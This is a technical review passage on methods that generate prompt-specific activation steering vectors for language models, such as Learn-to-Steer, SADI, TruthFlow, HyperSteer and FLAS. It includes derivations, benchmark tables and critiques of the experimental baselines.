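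The oracle, P2S, is given the right answer. In the safety test, this was only the type of request, which is often easy to tell from the prompt. On POPE, it is whether the object is present, which is the question the model is asked. P2S's 89.9 percent accuracy therefore shows how well steering can impose a known answer, and a predictor given only the prompt shouldn't be expected to match it.

L2S achieved 62 percent of the oracle's gain on the random subset, 44 percent on the popular one and 34 percent on the adversarial one. This decline makes sense if predicting the vector amounts to predicting the answer, because answers in the last two subsets are harder to predict.

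Parekh and colleagues also trained L2S on 70 percent of the POPE data, with the correct answers. A fair comparison would train a yes-or-no classifier on the same activations and use its output directly, but they did not include this baseline. If the classifier did as well as L2S, the gain would come from supervised training on POPE-like questions, and steering would just be an indirect way of giving the answer.

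They did test L2S on image descriptions, where a yes-or-no classifier would not help. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell only from 52.8 to 51.8 percent, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 17.3 to 16.1 percent. (The published table appears to reverse the two labels.) A judge model preferred the steered description 64 percent of the time, so L2S may have improved the descriptions in other ways. There was no comparison with a single vector.

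### Why squared error produces an average

Training with squared error has a predictable weakness. Suppose that prompts with the same activation h can need different vectors z, and let μ(h) be the average of those vectors. For any prediction g(h), the expected squared error is

E[|z − g(h)|² | h] = E[|z − μ(h)|² | h] + |μ(h) − g(h)|²

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, but it is zero because z − μ(h) averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is smallest when g(h) = μ(h). The best prediction is therefore an average over the vectors the prompt might need.

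If the activation contains no information about which vector is needed, μ(h) is the mean of all the training vectors, whatever the prompt, so the trained network can do no more than a single vector could.

Partial information leads to a partial compromise. In the example of safe answers, criminal requests need (4, 0) and medical questions need (0, 4). If a prompt has probability q of being criminal, the best prediction is (4q, 4(1 − q)), with an expected squared error of

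32q(1 − q)

This error is 8 when q is 0.5, the same as for the single vector, and 2.88 when q is 0.9. A selector that always used the more likely vector would have an error of 3.2 at q = 0.9, so blending is slightly better by this measure. But the effect of steering may not be proportional to distance. At q = 0.6 the prediction is (2.4, 1.6), which might be too weak to produce either a refusal or a referral.

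On POPE, the same rule gives (2q − 1)w, where q is the probability that the answer is yes. This vector steers toward "yes" when q is above 0.5 and toward "no" when q is below 0.5. It shrinks to zero as q approaches 0.5, so under squared error L2S steers less when the prompt leaves the answer uncertain.

The extra loss terms don't remove the problem. Absolute error is lowest at the median of each coordinate, which at q = 0.6 is (4, 0), so the network would pick the more common vector. The cosine term is lowest at the average direction. A different loss can change the network's guess, but the network can identify the right vector only from information in the input.

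### Testing for collapse to the mean

To find out whether a predictor has learned more than the mean, compare their errors on prompts that were not in the training data:

R² = 1 − Σ|zᵢ − g(hᵢ)|² / Σ|zᵢ − z̄|²

Here z̄ is the mean of the training vectors. An R² of 1 means that the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 or less means that they are no better than always predicting the mean. In the safety data of Parekh and colleagues, predicting the mean gave a squared error of 0.017 per coordinate, so a predictor with an error of 0.0085 would have an R² of 0.5.

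A high cosine similarity can be misleading. The mean vector had an average cosine of 0.73 with the P2S vectors, but it steered much worse than L2S. A trained network could also reach 0.73 without learning anything about individual prompts, so its cosine should be compared with the mean vector's.

It also helps to compare how much the predictions and the true vectors vary between prompts. If the predictions vary a lot but R² is near zero, the network is responding to irrelevant features of the prompt, which suggests overfitting. If they hardly vary, the network has collapsed to the mean, and an activation from a different layer may contain the missing information. Parekh and colleagues found that all but the earliest layers worked well as input in their safety test, and later ones worked slightly better.

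Averaging the predicted vectors before checking them hides how they vary between prompts. *MetaSteer* (2026), whose method adapts to both the prompt and the target concept, compares the method's average change for each concept with that concept's CAA vector. In the example of safe answers, a perfect system would add (4, 0) to half the prompts and (0, 4) to the rest. Its average change would be (2, 2), which has a cosine of 1 with the mean difference, so the system would appear to have collapsed to that one direction when it had not. A low cosine isn't conclusive either because, as the paper acknowledges, the changes could still follow some other fixed direction.

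### Computing a contrast for every test prompt

P2S is unusable in practice because it needs completions that reveal the right behaviour, but some contrasts don't need them. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered audio-language models to reason step by step. For each spoken test question, they ran the model with and without a short instruction to reason, and subtracted the activations at the end of the prompt. They then added the difference while the model answered the version with the instruction. This requires two extra passes over the prompt, but no training or correct answer.

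They compared these individual vectors with two fixed ones, which averaged the same kind of difference over 100 mathematics problems. One fixed vector came from spoken versions of the problems and the other from written versions. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four sets of spoken mathematics and science questions:

| Model | Reasoning prompt, no steering | Vector from each question | Fixed vector from speech | Fixed vector from text |
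|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 50.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 57.9 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 35.9 |

Averaged over the models, the individual vectors gained 1.9 points, the fixed vector from speech gained 1.4 and the fixed vector from text gained 2.5. Computing a new contrast for each question was therefore better than using the fixed vector from speech but worse than using the one from text, even though the models never heard the written problems it came from.

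This is to be expected when every prompt needs the same behaviour. Each difference then has a useful part shared by all questions and a part specific to its question. Averaging 100 differences keeps the shared part and cancels most of the rest, while a vector from one question contains both in full. Adapting the vector to the prompt therefore helps only if the part that varies is useful. On Voxtral, the individual vectors were also more sensitive to strength. Their accuracy peaked at a low strength and fell quickly above it, while the fixed vectors worked over a wider range.

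### SADI: rescaling the prompt's own activation

SADI avoids both a trained predictor and a new contrast. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, first compute the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers across the whole model. They select the K elements where it is largest, which can be attention heads, neurons or parts of the residual stream. For a new prompt with activation a, SADI makes only those elements larger:

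a′ = a + δ(a ⊙ M)

The mask M is 1 for the selected elements and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and δ is the strength. Suppose the mask selects the first two of three elements and δ is 0.5. An activation of (3, −1, 2) then gets a push of (1.5, −0.5, 0), and an activation of (−2, 4, 1) gets (−1, 2, 0). The directions of the two pushes differ by 135°, although both prompts use the same mask.

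SADI uses the mean difference to choose which elements to change, but it doesn't use the sign of that difference when changing them. If correct answers have higher values in the first element, the second activation needs to increase there, but SADI makes it more negative. SADI strengthens whatever the model is already doing in the selected elements, which helps only if that tends to be right.

On seven multiple-choice tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 64.9 percent without steering, 67.7 with ITI, 68.4 with CAA and 70.1 with the attention-head version of SADI. Much of the lead over CAA came from StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending to a story. SADI scored 79.8 percent there and CAA 74.7. Without this task, the average lead shrinks from 1.7 to 1.1 points. The other two versions of SADI had lower averages than both ITI and CAA. The residual-stream version also lowered truth-times-info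 on TruthfulQA from 66.5 to 25.4 percent, while the attention-head version raised it to 76.6.

Wang and colleagues tested the attention-head version against two variants. One used a random mask, and the other kept the real mask but added the mean difference, so every prompt got the same steering vector.

| Task | No steering | SADI | Random mask | Real mask, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 70.8 | 78.8 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
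| StoryCloze | 65.1 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 69.4 |
| Winogrande | 50.9 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| SST2 | 88.6 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| TriviaQA | 41.6 | 44.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |

SADI beat the fixed-vector variant on all five tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence for adapting to the prompt. But the fixed-vector variant is a weak baseline, since CAA scored 75.2 percent on COPA and 74.7 percent on StoryCloze. A mean difference is also usually much smaller than the activation, so the fixed-vector variant needs a higher δ to change the activation by the same amount.

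The random mask also beat the fixed vector on every task, achieving between 20 and 92 percent of SADI's gain. Enlarging parts of the activation evidently helps on these tasks even when those parts are chosen without contrastive pairs, so finding the right places to steer explains only part of SADI's results.

Examples in the prompt can also reduce the benefit of steering. On SST5, a sentiment test with five ratings, SADI raised accuracy from 28.2 to 35.4 percent when the prompt had no examples. Adding five examples without steering gave 53.2 percent, and using both gave 54.1 percent.

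### TruthFlow: moving from the prompt to a correction

TruthFlow, by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, predicts a vector for each question, as L2S does, but with a flow-matching model. Such a model learns how to move points gradually from one distribution to another. Here the starting point is the activation h at the end of the question, and the target is the correction z, the average activation over a true answer minus the average over a false one. The point at time t between 0 and 1 is

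(1 − t)h + tz

and the network learns to predict the velocity, z − h, from the point and the time. For a new question, TruthFlow starts at h and follows the predicted velocities in 16 steps. The end point is the steering vector.

The second stage removes noise. Wang and colleagues find the 10 to 20 directions that account for most of the training corrections and keep only the part of the predicted vector that lies along them. They then add the result to every token, including those in the prompt.

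Flow models can reproduce several distinct targets, whereas training with squared error gives their average. But they can't supply information missing from the activations. In the example of safe answers, if the activations did not indicate which type of request the prompt contained, an ideal flow would assign (4, 0) to half the prompts and (0, 4) to the other half, regardless of which vector was right for each. Half the vectors would be right and half would have a squared error of 32, so the average error would be 16, twice that of the average vector.

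Wang and colleagues trained TruthFlow on 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 409. The table shows truth-times-info in percent, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | No steering | ITI | Best rival | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.6 | 43.1 | 49.5 (TruthX) | 54.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.8 | 47.4 | 53.0 (NL-ITI) | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.0 | 49.3 | 50.9 (DoLa) | 61.2 |
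| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 75.5 (Activation Decoding) | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 73.6 (Activation Decoding) | 74.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.3 | 61.5 | 61.5 (ITI) | 73.4 |

TruthFlow came first on all six models, with an average gain of 7.8 points over no steering. On three of them, it beat the best rival by only about 1.2 points, or five questions. The results also depend heavily on the layer: on Llama 3, the best layer scored 61.2 percent and the next best 54.4. Wang and colleagues describe splitting the data only into training and test halves, so they may have chosen settings such as the layer on the test questions, which would inflate the scores.

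Most of the gain on Llama 3 came from the second stage. The predicted vectors alone raised truth-times-info only from 48.0 to 48.2 percent, and adding the second stage raised it to 61.2. The strength also rose from 1.0 to 4.3 with the second stage, because removing noise made the vectors shorter. On Gemma 2, where the strength stayed the same, the predicted vectors alone raised the score from 58.3 to 64.7 percent, and the second stage raised it to 73.4.

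It is unclear how much the variation between questions matters. A natural test would compare TruthFlow with a single mean-difference vector at the same layer, limited to the same 10 to 20 directions and tuned equally well. Wang and colleagues compared TruthFlow with ITI, which steers attention heads and did worse than no steering on four of the six models. They also found that keeping too few directions greatly reduced the benefit. This suggests that one direction is not enough, but the direction that accounts for most of the variation need not be the best single steering vector.

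TruthFlow had little effect on other datasets. On Llama 3, truth-times-info rose from 50.4 to 51.2 percent on Natural Questions and from 55.4 to 56.5 on TriviaQA, and it stayed at 33.9 on HaluEval. ITI lowered all three scores substantially. Wang and colleagues treat this as strong transfer, but they reduced TruthFlow's strength from 4.3 to between 0.5 and 1.5 for these tests, so the safest conclusion is that weak steering did no harm.

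Other researchers have since used flow matching for different goals. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* applies it to shorten long chains of reasoning. FLAS uses a similar idea but also takes a written request as input.

### Steering Vector Fields: a new direction at every activation

L2S and TruthFlow fix the vector before the answer begins. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, let the direction change with the activation as the model writes. They train a function S(h) to score how strongly an activation expresses the target concept and steer in the direction that raises the score fastest:

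v(h) = ∇S(h)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the score's rate of change along each coordinate. For example, suppose h has two coordinates, a and b, and the score is their product, ab. The gradient is then (b, a), so steering adds more to whichever coordinate is lower. At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), which mainly raises the second coordinate, and at (1, 3) it is (3, 1), which mainly raises the first.

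The scorer has to be nonlinear for this to work. A linear score w·h + c has the same gradient, w, at every h, so every prompt gets the same vector. Converting the score to a probability, as many classifiers do, changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Another problem is that a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be poor for producing it, as with the classifier's weights in ITI.

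Li and colleagues place several layers in a shared concept space so that steering at one layer is consistent with steering at the others. They report stronger and more reliable control than with static vectors across several models and tasks. They designed the method partly for long answers, where a fixed vector can become less suitable as the text develops. Yang and colleagues describe a closely related method, ODESteer, which also follows the gradient of a learned nonlinear function but takes several small steps, recalculating the direction after each one.

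Following a gradient also carries a risk that adding a stored vector doesn't. The scorer learns from a limited set of activations, and steering can move the model outside that set, where a higher score may not mean more of the wanted behaviour. Smaller steps follow the scorer more closely but can't correct its mistakes. The score will rise whether or not the answer improves, so a separate judge has to check the finished text.

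## Generating a vector from a written request and the prompt

Each predictor in the previous section is trained for one goal, so a new goal requires new training. HyperSteer, the hypernetwork of Sun and colleagues, takes a written steering request as input along with the prompt. Given the prompt "Explain how to sort lists of numbers" and the request "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", it produces a vector for that combination, which makes it a v(x, s) system. Sun and colleagues also trained a v(s) version on the same examples, and comparing the two helps show what the prompt contributes.

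### How HyperSteer produces a vector

The generator is itself a language model. Sun and colleagues copied the model they wanted to steer, removed some of the later layers, and gave each remaining layer an extra component that looks at the prompt. The original model stays frozen and only the copy learns. Steering one answer takes five steps:

1. Run the frozen model on the prompt without steering and save the residual stream at layer 20, one activation per token.
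2. Split the request into tokens and turn them into vectors with the model's own embedding table.
3. Pass these vectors through the generator's layers. In each one, the request tokens first exchange information with each other (self-attention) and then take in information from the saved prompt activations (cross-attention). A feed-forward network processes the result.
4. Take the vector at the last request token in the last layer and pass it through a small network. The output is the steering vector, Δ, which has as many numbers as an activation.
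5. Add Δ to the residual stream of the frozen model at layer 20, at every token position, while it writes the answer.

In cross-attention, every request token i has a query vector qᵢ, and every prompt token j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector uⱼ. The request token receives

Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger where qᵢ and kⱼ match better. With two prompt tokens and match scores of 1.1 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so most of the information comes from the first token. HyperSteer has eight such attention heads in every layer.

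The generator's self-attention parts start with the weights of the original model, and its cross-attention parts start with random weights. For Gemma 2 2B, the generator has 22 layers and the model has 26, but each generator layer is about 1.18 times as large as a model layer, so the two networks are almost exactly the same size. For Gemma 2 9B, the generator has 34 layers and the model has 42.

The equations in the HyperSteer paper's appendix take the cross-attention keys and values from the generator's own activations, but the main text takes them from the frozen model. Only the main text's version gives the generator access to the prompt. Anyone rebuilding HyperSteer can check such details in the AxBench code published by Wu and colleagues, which includes a HyperSteer demonstration.

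### HyperDAS, the predecessor

The design is a simplified version of *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for finding where a model holds a particular kind of information, such as the country a city is in. Its hypernetwork takes a description of that information and cross-attends to the activations of Llama 3 8B on two texts, for example "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It selects the tokens that carry the country, here the last part of "Vienna" and the word "Paris", and a set of directions within their activations. HyperDAS then replaces the part of the Vienna activation along those directions with the corresponding part of the Paris activation. If the hypernetwork has found the right tokens and directions, Llama continues "Vienna is in" with "France".

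Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the first holds the country. If the activation is (2, 5) for Vienna and (7, 1) for Paris, patching the country from Paris into the Vienna activation gives (7, 5). The second coordinate, which might hold the population, does not change.

HyperDAS finds the directions by reflecting a learned set of perpendicular directions. Its generator outputs a vector v, which defines the reflection

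H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

A reflection preserves right angles, so the new directions are perpendicular too. HyperSteer also takes one vector from the last token of the description, but adds it directly to the activations.

RAVEL, a benchmark for this task, averages how often a patch changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. HyperDAS scored 84.7 percent with a separate generator for each of five kinds of entity and 80.7 percent with one generator for all five. The best earlier method scored 76.0 percent. In one measured case, training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training the earlier method.

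HyperSteer drops the second text and the choice of tokens, and reads one layer of the model instead of all of them. It also drops HyperDAS's precaution of hiding the part of the text that would allow an easy shortcut, which was meant to keep such a powerful generator from putting new information into the model instead of finding what was already there. HyperSteer's generator reads the whole prompt and is as large as the model it steers, so it could work out part of the answer itself and pass it on in the vector. This is fine if only a good answer matters, but a HyperSteer vector that works is weak evidence that the steered model has a matching concept of its own.

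### Training on 16,000 requests

The requests come from AxBench, which takes them from labels for sparse-autoencoder directions in Gemma 2. They include "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "references to legal terminology and concepts related to law and justice". About 16,000 requests, each with 72 prompts, give about 1.15 million training examples. The prompts are everyday instructions, programming tasks and mathematics problems.

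For every example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer that follows the prompt and expresses the concept. AxBench also supplies answers without the concept, but HyperSteer doesn't use them. Wu and colleagues put the cost of building such data at less than one cent per concept.

Training makes the frozen model more likely to produce the example answer when the vector is present. If y₁ to y_T are the tokens of that answer, the loss is

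L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h + Δ)

The error signal passes back through the frozen model's later layers to Δ and then into the generator. Sun and colleagues made three passes over the data. They used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 12 for the smaller model, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 4 for the larger one. Each run used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Learn-to-Steer needs a target vector for every training prompt and learns to reproduce it, whereas HyperSteer needs only a target answer. Several vectors may produce that answer equally well, and HyperSteer's generator can learn whichever is easiest to predict.

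Training on answers written by GPT-4o-mini complicates the evaluation, because AxBench uses the same model as the judge. When Sun and colleagues trained on answers written by Gemma 2 2B instead, the scores were lower. They suggest that Gemma's answers may be worse or that the judge may score text higher when it resembles its own. This bias would help every method trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers, but not prompting, where Gemma writes in its own style.

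### ReFT-r1, one trained vector per request

The main single-vector baseline is ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench. It trains a separate direction w for every request by gradient descent. The same direction also serves to detect the concept in existing text. The detection score of token i is

max(0, hᵢ·w)

During training, ReFT-r1 multiplies w by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text and adds the result to the activations. If the scores are 0, 3, 1 and 5 and k is 2, it adds 4w. The loss combines the language-modelling loss above with a penalty that keeps the detection scores sparse.

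In the steering tests, the size of ReFT-r1's vector comes from the detection scores for the request as a whole, so every prompt with that request gets the same vector. A new request needs its own training examples and training run, and ReFT-r1 therefore has no score on requests it was not trained on.

### Three versions with different access to the prompt

Sun and colleagues compared three generators:

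- The no-context version reads only the request, so its vector is the same for every prompt.
- The in-context version reads the request and the prompt as one text.
- The cross-attention version is the full design described above.

They tested all three on two sets of 500 requests. The held-in requests were part of the training data, but the test prompts were new. The held-out requests were new as well. The table shows AxBench scores at layer 20:

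| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

On the smaller model, the no-context generator matches ReFT-r1 almost exactly on held-in requests. One network can therefore replace 500 separately trained vectors without loss, but training on thousands of other requests doesn't improve the score by itself. Adding cross-attention raises the score by 0.230. On the larger model, the no-context generator beats ReFT-r1 by 0.121, so shared training helps there, and cross-attention adds another 0.340.

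The benefit of using the prompt carries over to requests the generator did not see in training. On these held-out requests, cross-attention improves on the no-context version by 0.235 for the smaller model and 0.301 for the larger one.

This is the paper's closest comparison between a fixed vector and one made for each prompt. Both versions are hypernetworks of about the same size, trained on the same requests and answers to steer the same layer. They still differ in several ways besides access to the prompt:

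| Setting | No context | In context | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (2B / 9B) | 26 / 42 | 26 / 42 | 22 / 34 |
| Batch size (2B / 9B) | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 12 / 4 |
| Length of the vector before scaling | Always 1 | Free | Free |
| Detection penalty in the loss | Yes | No | No |

Batch size probably doesn't explain the cross-attention generator's advantage over the no-context generator, because cross-attention used larger batches on one model and smaller ones on the other, and did better on both. Vector length could explain part of it, because the cross-attention generator can steer some prompts harder than others and the no-context generator can't. *VISTA* (2026) describes a HyperSteer-inspired generator that adapts a model to a user's values. It fixes the vector's length at 1, which removes this ambiguity because only the direction varies.

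The in-context version can generate vectors of any length, with no detection penalty and with the full text of the prompt, yet on held-in requests it beats the no-context version by only 0.035 on the smaller model and 0.091 on the larger one. Free length alone therefore does little. It might do more in a generator that has better information about the prompt, so strength could still be part of the explanation.

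The form in which a generator receives the prompt seems to matter more than whether it receives the prompt at all. The in-context version gains surprisingly little. Both versions have the same information in principle, because the prompt's text determines the activations that cross-attention reads. But the in-context generator has to predict what the frozen model will do with the prompt, while the cross-attention generator gets the activations at the layer where it will add its vector.

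### Stronger single vectors

RePS has replaced ReFT-r1 as the best single vector on AxBench, according to the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain. It uses preference optimisation, which means training on pairs of answers, one better than the other. At layer 20, RePS scores 0.606 on the smaller model and 0.892 on the larger one. This reduces HyperSteer's lead over the best fixed vector to 0.136 and 0.199, a little over half its lead over the no-context version.

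The choice of layer also affects the scores. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scores 0.633 at layer 10 and 0.509 at layer 20, and RePS scores 0.756 and 0.606. RePS's fixed vector at layer 10 therefore does slightly better than HyperSteer at layer 20. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the requests at the two layers come from different autoencoders. But the layer-10 requests don't look easier, since prompting scores 0.698 on them and 0.731 on the layer-20 requests. HyperSteer has no published score at layer 10, where it might also do better.

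On the larger model, HyperSteer's 1.091 is well above every single-vector result on the leaderboard, so the case for prompt-specific vectors is stronger there. But HyperSteer differs from RePS in its training objective as well as its access to the prompt. Training a HyperSteer generator with the RePS objective, with and without cross-attention, would show whether the gains from the objective and from access to the prompt are additive.

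### How much the vectors change between prompts

Sun and colleagues also generated 2,500 vectors for ten held-out requests, 250 per request, and computed the cosine similarities between them. In the cross-attention version, vectors for the same request were closely aligned even though the prompts differed.

This suggests that the request largely determines the direction and the prompt only adjusts it. Small adjustments can still matter, as they did in the safety test of Learn-to-Steer. Taking prompts as input during training may also have helped the generator learn a better direction for each request, one that would work about as well if it were used unchanged for every prompt.

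Vectors for different requests also resembled each other more than they did in the no-context version. Sun and colleagues attribute this to wording and templates that the prompts share. Suppose each vector is the sum of two equally long parts at right angles, one common to all requests and one specific to its own request, and suppose the specific parts are also at right angles to each other. The vectors for any two requests then have a cosine of 0.5. The common part can't express any particular request, but it could still raise the score, for instance by pushing Gemma toward the style of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the training answers.

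The researchers also looked for structure among the vectors for a single request and found none. They suspect the test prompts were too similar in meaning. If so, AxBench is a weak test of whether vectors should differ between prompts, because few of its prompts need very different ones.

The attention patterns also suggest that the generator does not examine the prompt word by word. In both early and late layers, all the tokens of a request tended to attend to the same one or few prompt tokens. A few tokens can be enough, since by layer 20 the activation at one token contains information from the tokens before it.

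### New requests and the comparison with prompting

The paper's abstract describes HyperSteer as "on par" with prompting. This is accurate for held-in requests, where HyperSteer scores 0.742 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller model and 1.091 against 1.075 on the larger one. On held-out requests, HyperSteer scores 0.608 against 0.762 on the smaller model (80 percent of the prompting score) and 0.934 against 1.091 on the larger one (86 percent). The body of the paper says that HyperSteer falls behind here, but calls the gap slight.

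The held-out comparison matters more to someone who wants to type in a new request. Prompting needs no training on any request, and it scores slightly higher on the held-out set than on the held-in set, so the new requests are not harder. HyperSteer's score drops by 0.134 on the smaller model and 0.157 on the larger one because it was not trained on the held-out requests.

On the smaller model, at least 39 percent of HyperSteer's held-out answers must have scored 0, because every other possible score is at least 1. Of ten sample answers in the paper, five succeed and five fail. Four of the failures lack the requested concept, though two of those follow the user's instruction. The remaining failure partly includes the concept but doesn't follow the instruction.

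In the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini first turns each request into an explicit instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put this instruction before the prompt. This is a realistic way to use prompting, but it adds a second model.

HyperSteer has a clear advantage over methods that train one vector per request. It scores higher on held-out requests than ReFT-r1 does on requests it was trained on, by 0.099 on the smaller model and 0.304 on the larger one. On the larger model, HyperSteer also beats the best fine-tuning method, LoReFT, which learns a low-rank change to the activations and scores 0.777.

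HyperSteer looks better on the AxBench leaderboard, where it ranks first at 0.917 and prompting second at 0.894. These averages include only held-in requests. Prompting's average covers all four combinations of model and layer, but HyperSteer's covers only two, on which prompting averages 0.903. Yang and colleagues have since tested HyperSteer independently and measured a wider set of side effects.

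### More training requests

Sun and colleagues trained generators on between 10 and 16,000 requests to measure the effect of more data. Held-out scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Cross-attention did best at every size.

This trend implies that adding data alone would be a slow way to catch up with prompting. Going from 10 to 16,000 requests amounts to 3.2 tenfold increases. Scores can't be negative, so the smaller model gained at most 0.608 over that range, or 0.19 per tenfold increase. At that rate, closing the gap of 0.154 would take at least 6.5 times as many requests, or more than 100,000. A different design may need fewer. FLAS, from *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), beats prompting on held-out requests after training on the same 16,000.

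### Starting weights, depth and copied vectors

The paper tests several design choices on Gemma 2 2B, after one pass over the data:

| Version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, random starting weights | 0.601 | 0.582 |
| Cross-attention, pretrained starting weights | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| Cross-attention, 2 layers | 0.707 | 0.549 |
| Cross-attention, 4 layers | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Cross-attention, 8 layers | 0.721 | 0.610 |
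| Cross-attention, 20 layers | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| No context, copying ReFT-r1 vectors | 0.511 | 0.375 |
| No context, language-modelling loss | 0.517 | 0.340 |

These tests used only ten requests with ten prompts each, which gives 100 answers per score, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

Starting HyperSteer from the original model's weights raised its held-in score by 0.132 (the paper's text gives 0.112) and its held-out score by 0.041. HyperDAS had gained nothing from pretrained weights, possibly because its benchmark covers only 23 attributes, while HyperSteer has to interpret thousands of different descriptions.

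Increasing the generator from 2 to 20 layers added 0.026 on held-in requests and 0.074 on held-out ones. If the difference is real, a 2-layer generator is nearly as good for a fixed list of known requests, and the extra depth helps mainly on new ones.

In the last two rows, the generator never sees the prompt. One version learned to copy the vectors that ReFT-r1 had already found, with the loss

1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + |Δ − Δ*|²

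where Δ* is the ReFT-r1 vector. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(Δ, Δ*), so the whole loss is 3(1 − cos(Δ, Δ*)) and depends only on direction. Copying worked about as well as training on answers. Sun and colleagues chose the language-modelling loss, which has the practical advantage that nobody needs to train thousands of vectors first.

### What training costs

A large generator is expensive to train, but the cost is spread over many requests. Sun and colleagues measured the computation needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten held-in requests, in teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), and divided it by the number of requests in the training data. ReFT-r1 takes about 666 per request however many there are. For HyperSteer with c requests, they fitted the curve

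cost per request = 87.7 + 1521.1 × e^(−0.0034c)

| Requests | HyperSteer, cost per request | ReFT-r1, cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | 666 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 666 |
| 284 | 666 | 666 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 666 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 666 |

On this curve, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 take the same total compute at about 284 requests. At 16,000 requests, HyperSteer takes as much compute as training about 2,100 ReFT-r1 vectors, which is less than a seventh of what training one for each request would take. For only a dozen behaviours, training a separate vector for each would take less compute than HyperSteer.

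These figures cover only the training needed to reach ReFT-r1's level. HyperSteer's best scores come after three full passes over the data, which may take considerably more compute. The figures also leave out the compute and memory needed to use each method. An operator can store a ReFT-r1 vector, or one from the no-context generator, and reuse it without recomputing it. The cross-attention version must run the frozen model on the prompt and then run the generator before it can begin answering, and keeping both networks loaded takes about twice the memory.

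*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the size of HyperSteer's generator as a practical limitation. Its own generator, for image models, is about a thousand times smaller than the model it steers. For language models, *VISTA* uses a generator with 2.4 million parameters to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but the generator's input is a compact summary of a user's values, which is much simpler than free text.

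### Narrow requests and broad interventions

Most labels from sparse autoencoders describe what a text contains, such as legal terms, Java interfaces or references to time, so an answer can satisfy them by mentioning the right things. For requests such as "refuse if the user intends harm, and otherwise recommend an expert", the right behaviour depends on the prompt. A v(x, s) system could help most with these requests, but HyperSteer's results provide little evidence about them. Sun and colleagues name the limited range of concepts as a key weakness and suggest collecting harder requests from people or other good sources. They also tested only Gemma 2 models.

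Adding the vector at every token is another weakness. The researchers adopted this practice from earlier work and suggest that a more selective method could reduce side effects. In a request for C++ syntax, for example, the code may need strong steering and the explanation around it none, but both get the same vector. HyperDAS already chose which tokens to change, so a generator that also chooses where to steer would restore that ability.

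## Generators that replace the single added vector or serve other targets

HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token of an answer. FLAS, by Jin and colleagues, computes a separate change for each token and applies it in small steps whose direction can vary. UniSteer also edits each token's activation separately, by partly turning it into noise and rebuilding it. HyperTransport uses a hypernetwork to steer image generators, and VISTA uses one to adapt a model to individual users. Neither hypernetwork takes the prompt as input.

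### How FLAS changes an activation

FLAS trains a network to predict a velocity v(h, t, s) from the current activation h, a time t and the steering request s. Starting from the unsteered activation h₀, it makes N moves:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, s)

The final activation, h_N, replaces h₀ in the residual stream. The total time T sets the strength. By default FLAS uses three steps and T = 2, so each step moves the activation by two thirds of the velocity.

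Suppose the velocity at an activation (a, b) is (1, a). With T = 3 and three steps, an activation at (0, 0) moves to (1, 0), then (2, 1), then (3, 3). One that starts at (2, 0) moves to (3, 2), (4, 5) and (5, 9), a total change of (3, 9). The two activations therefore move in different directions for the same request. Changing T can also change the direction. With T = 6 and still three steps, the first activation ends at (6, 12) instead of (3, 3). Doubling the strength of an ordinary vector only makes the change twice as long.

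An ordinary steering vector is a special case. If the velocity depends only on the request, all N steps add the same amount, and the result is

h_N = h₀ + T v(s)

which is a fixed vector with strength T.

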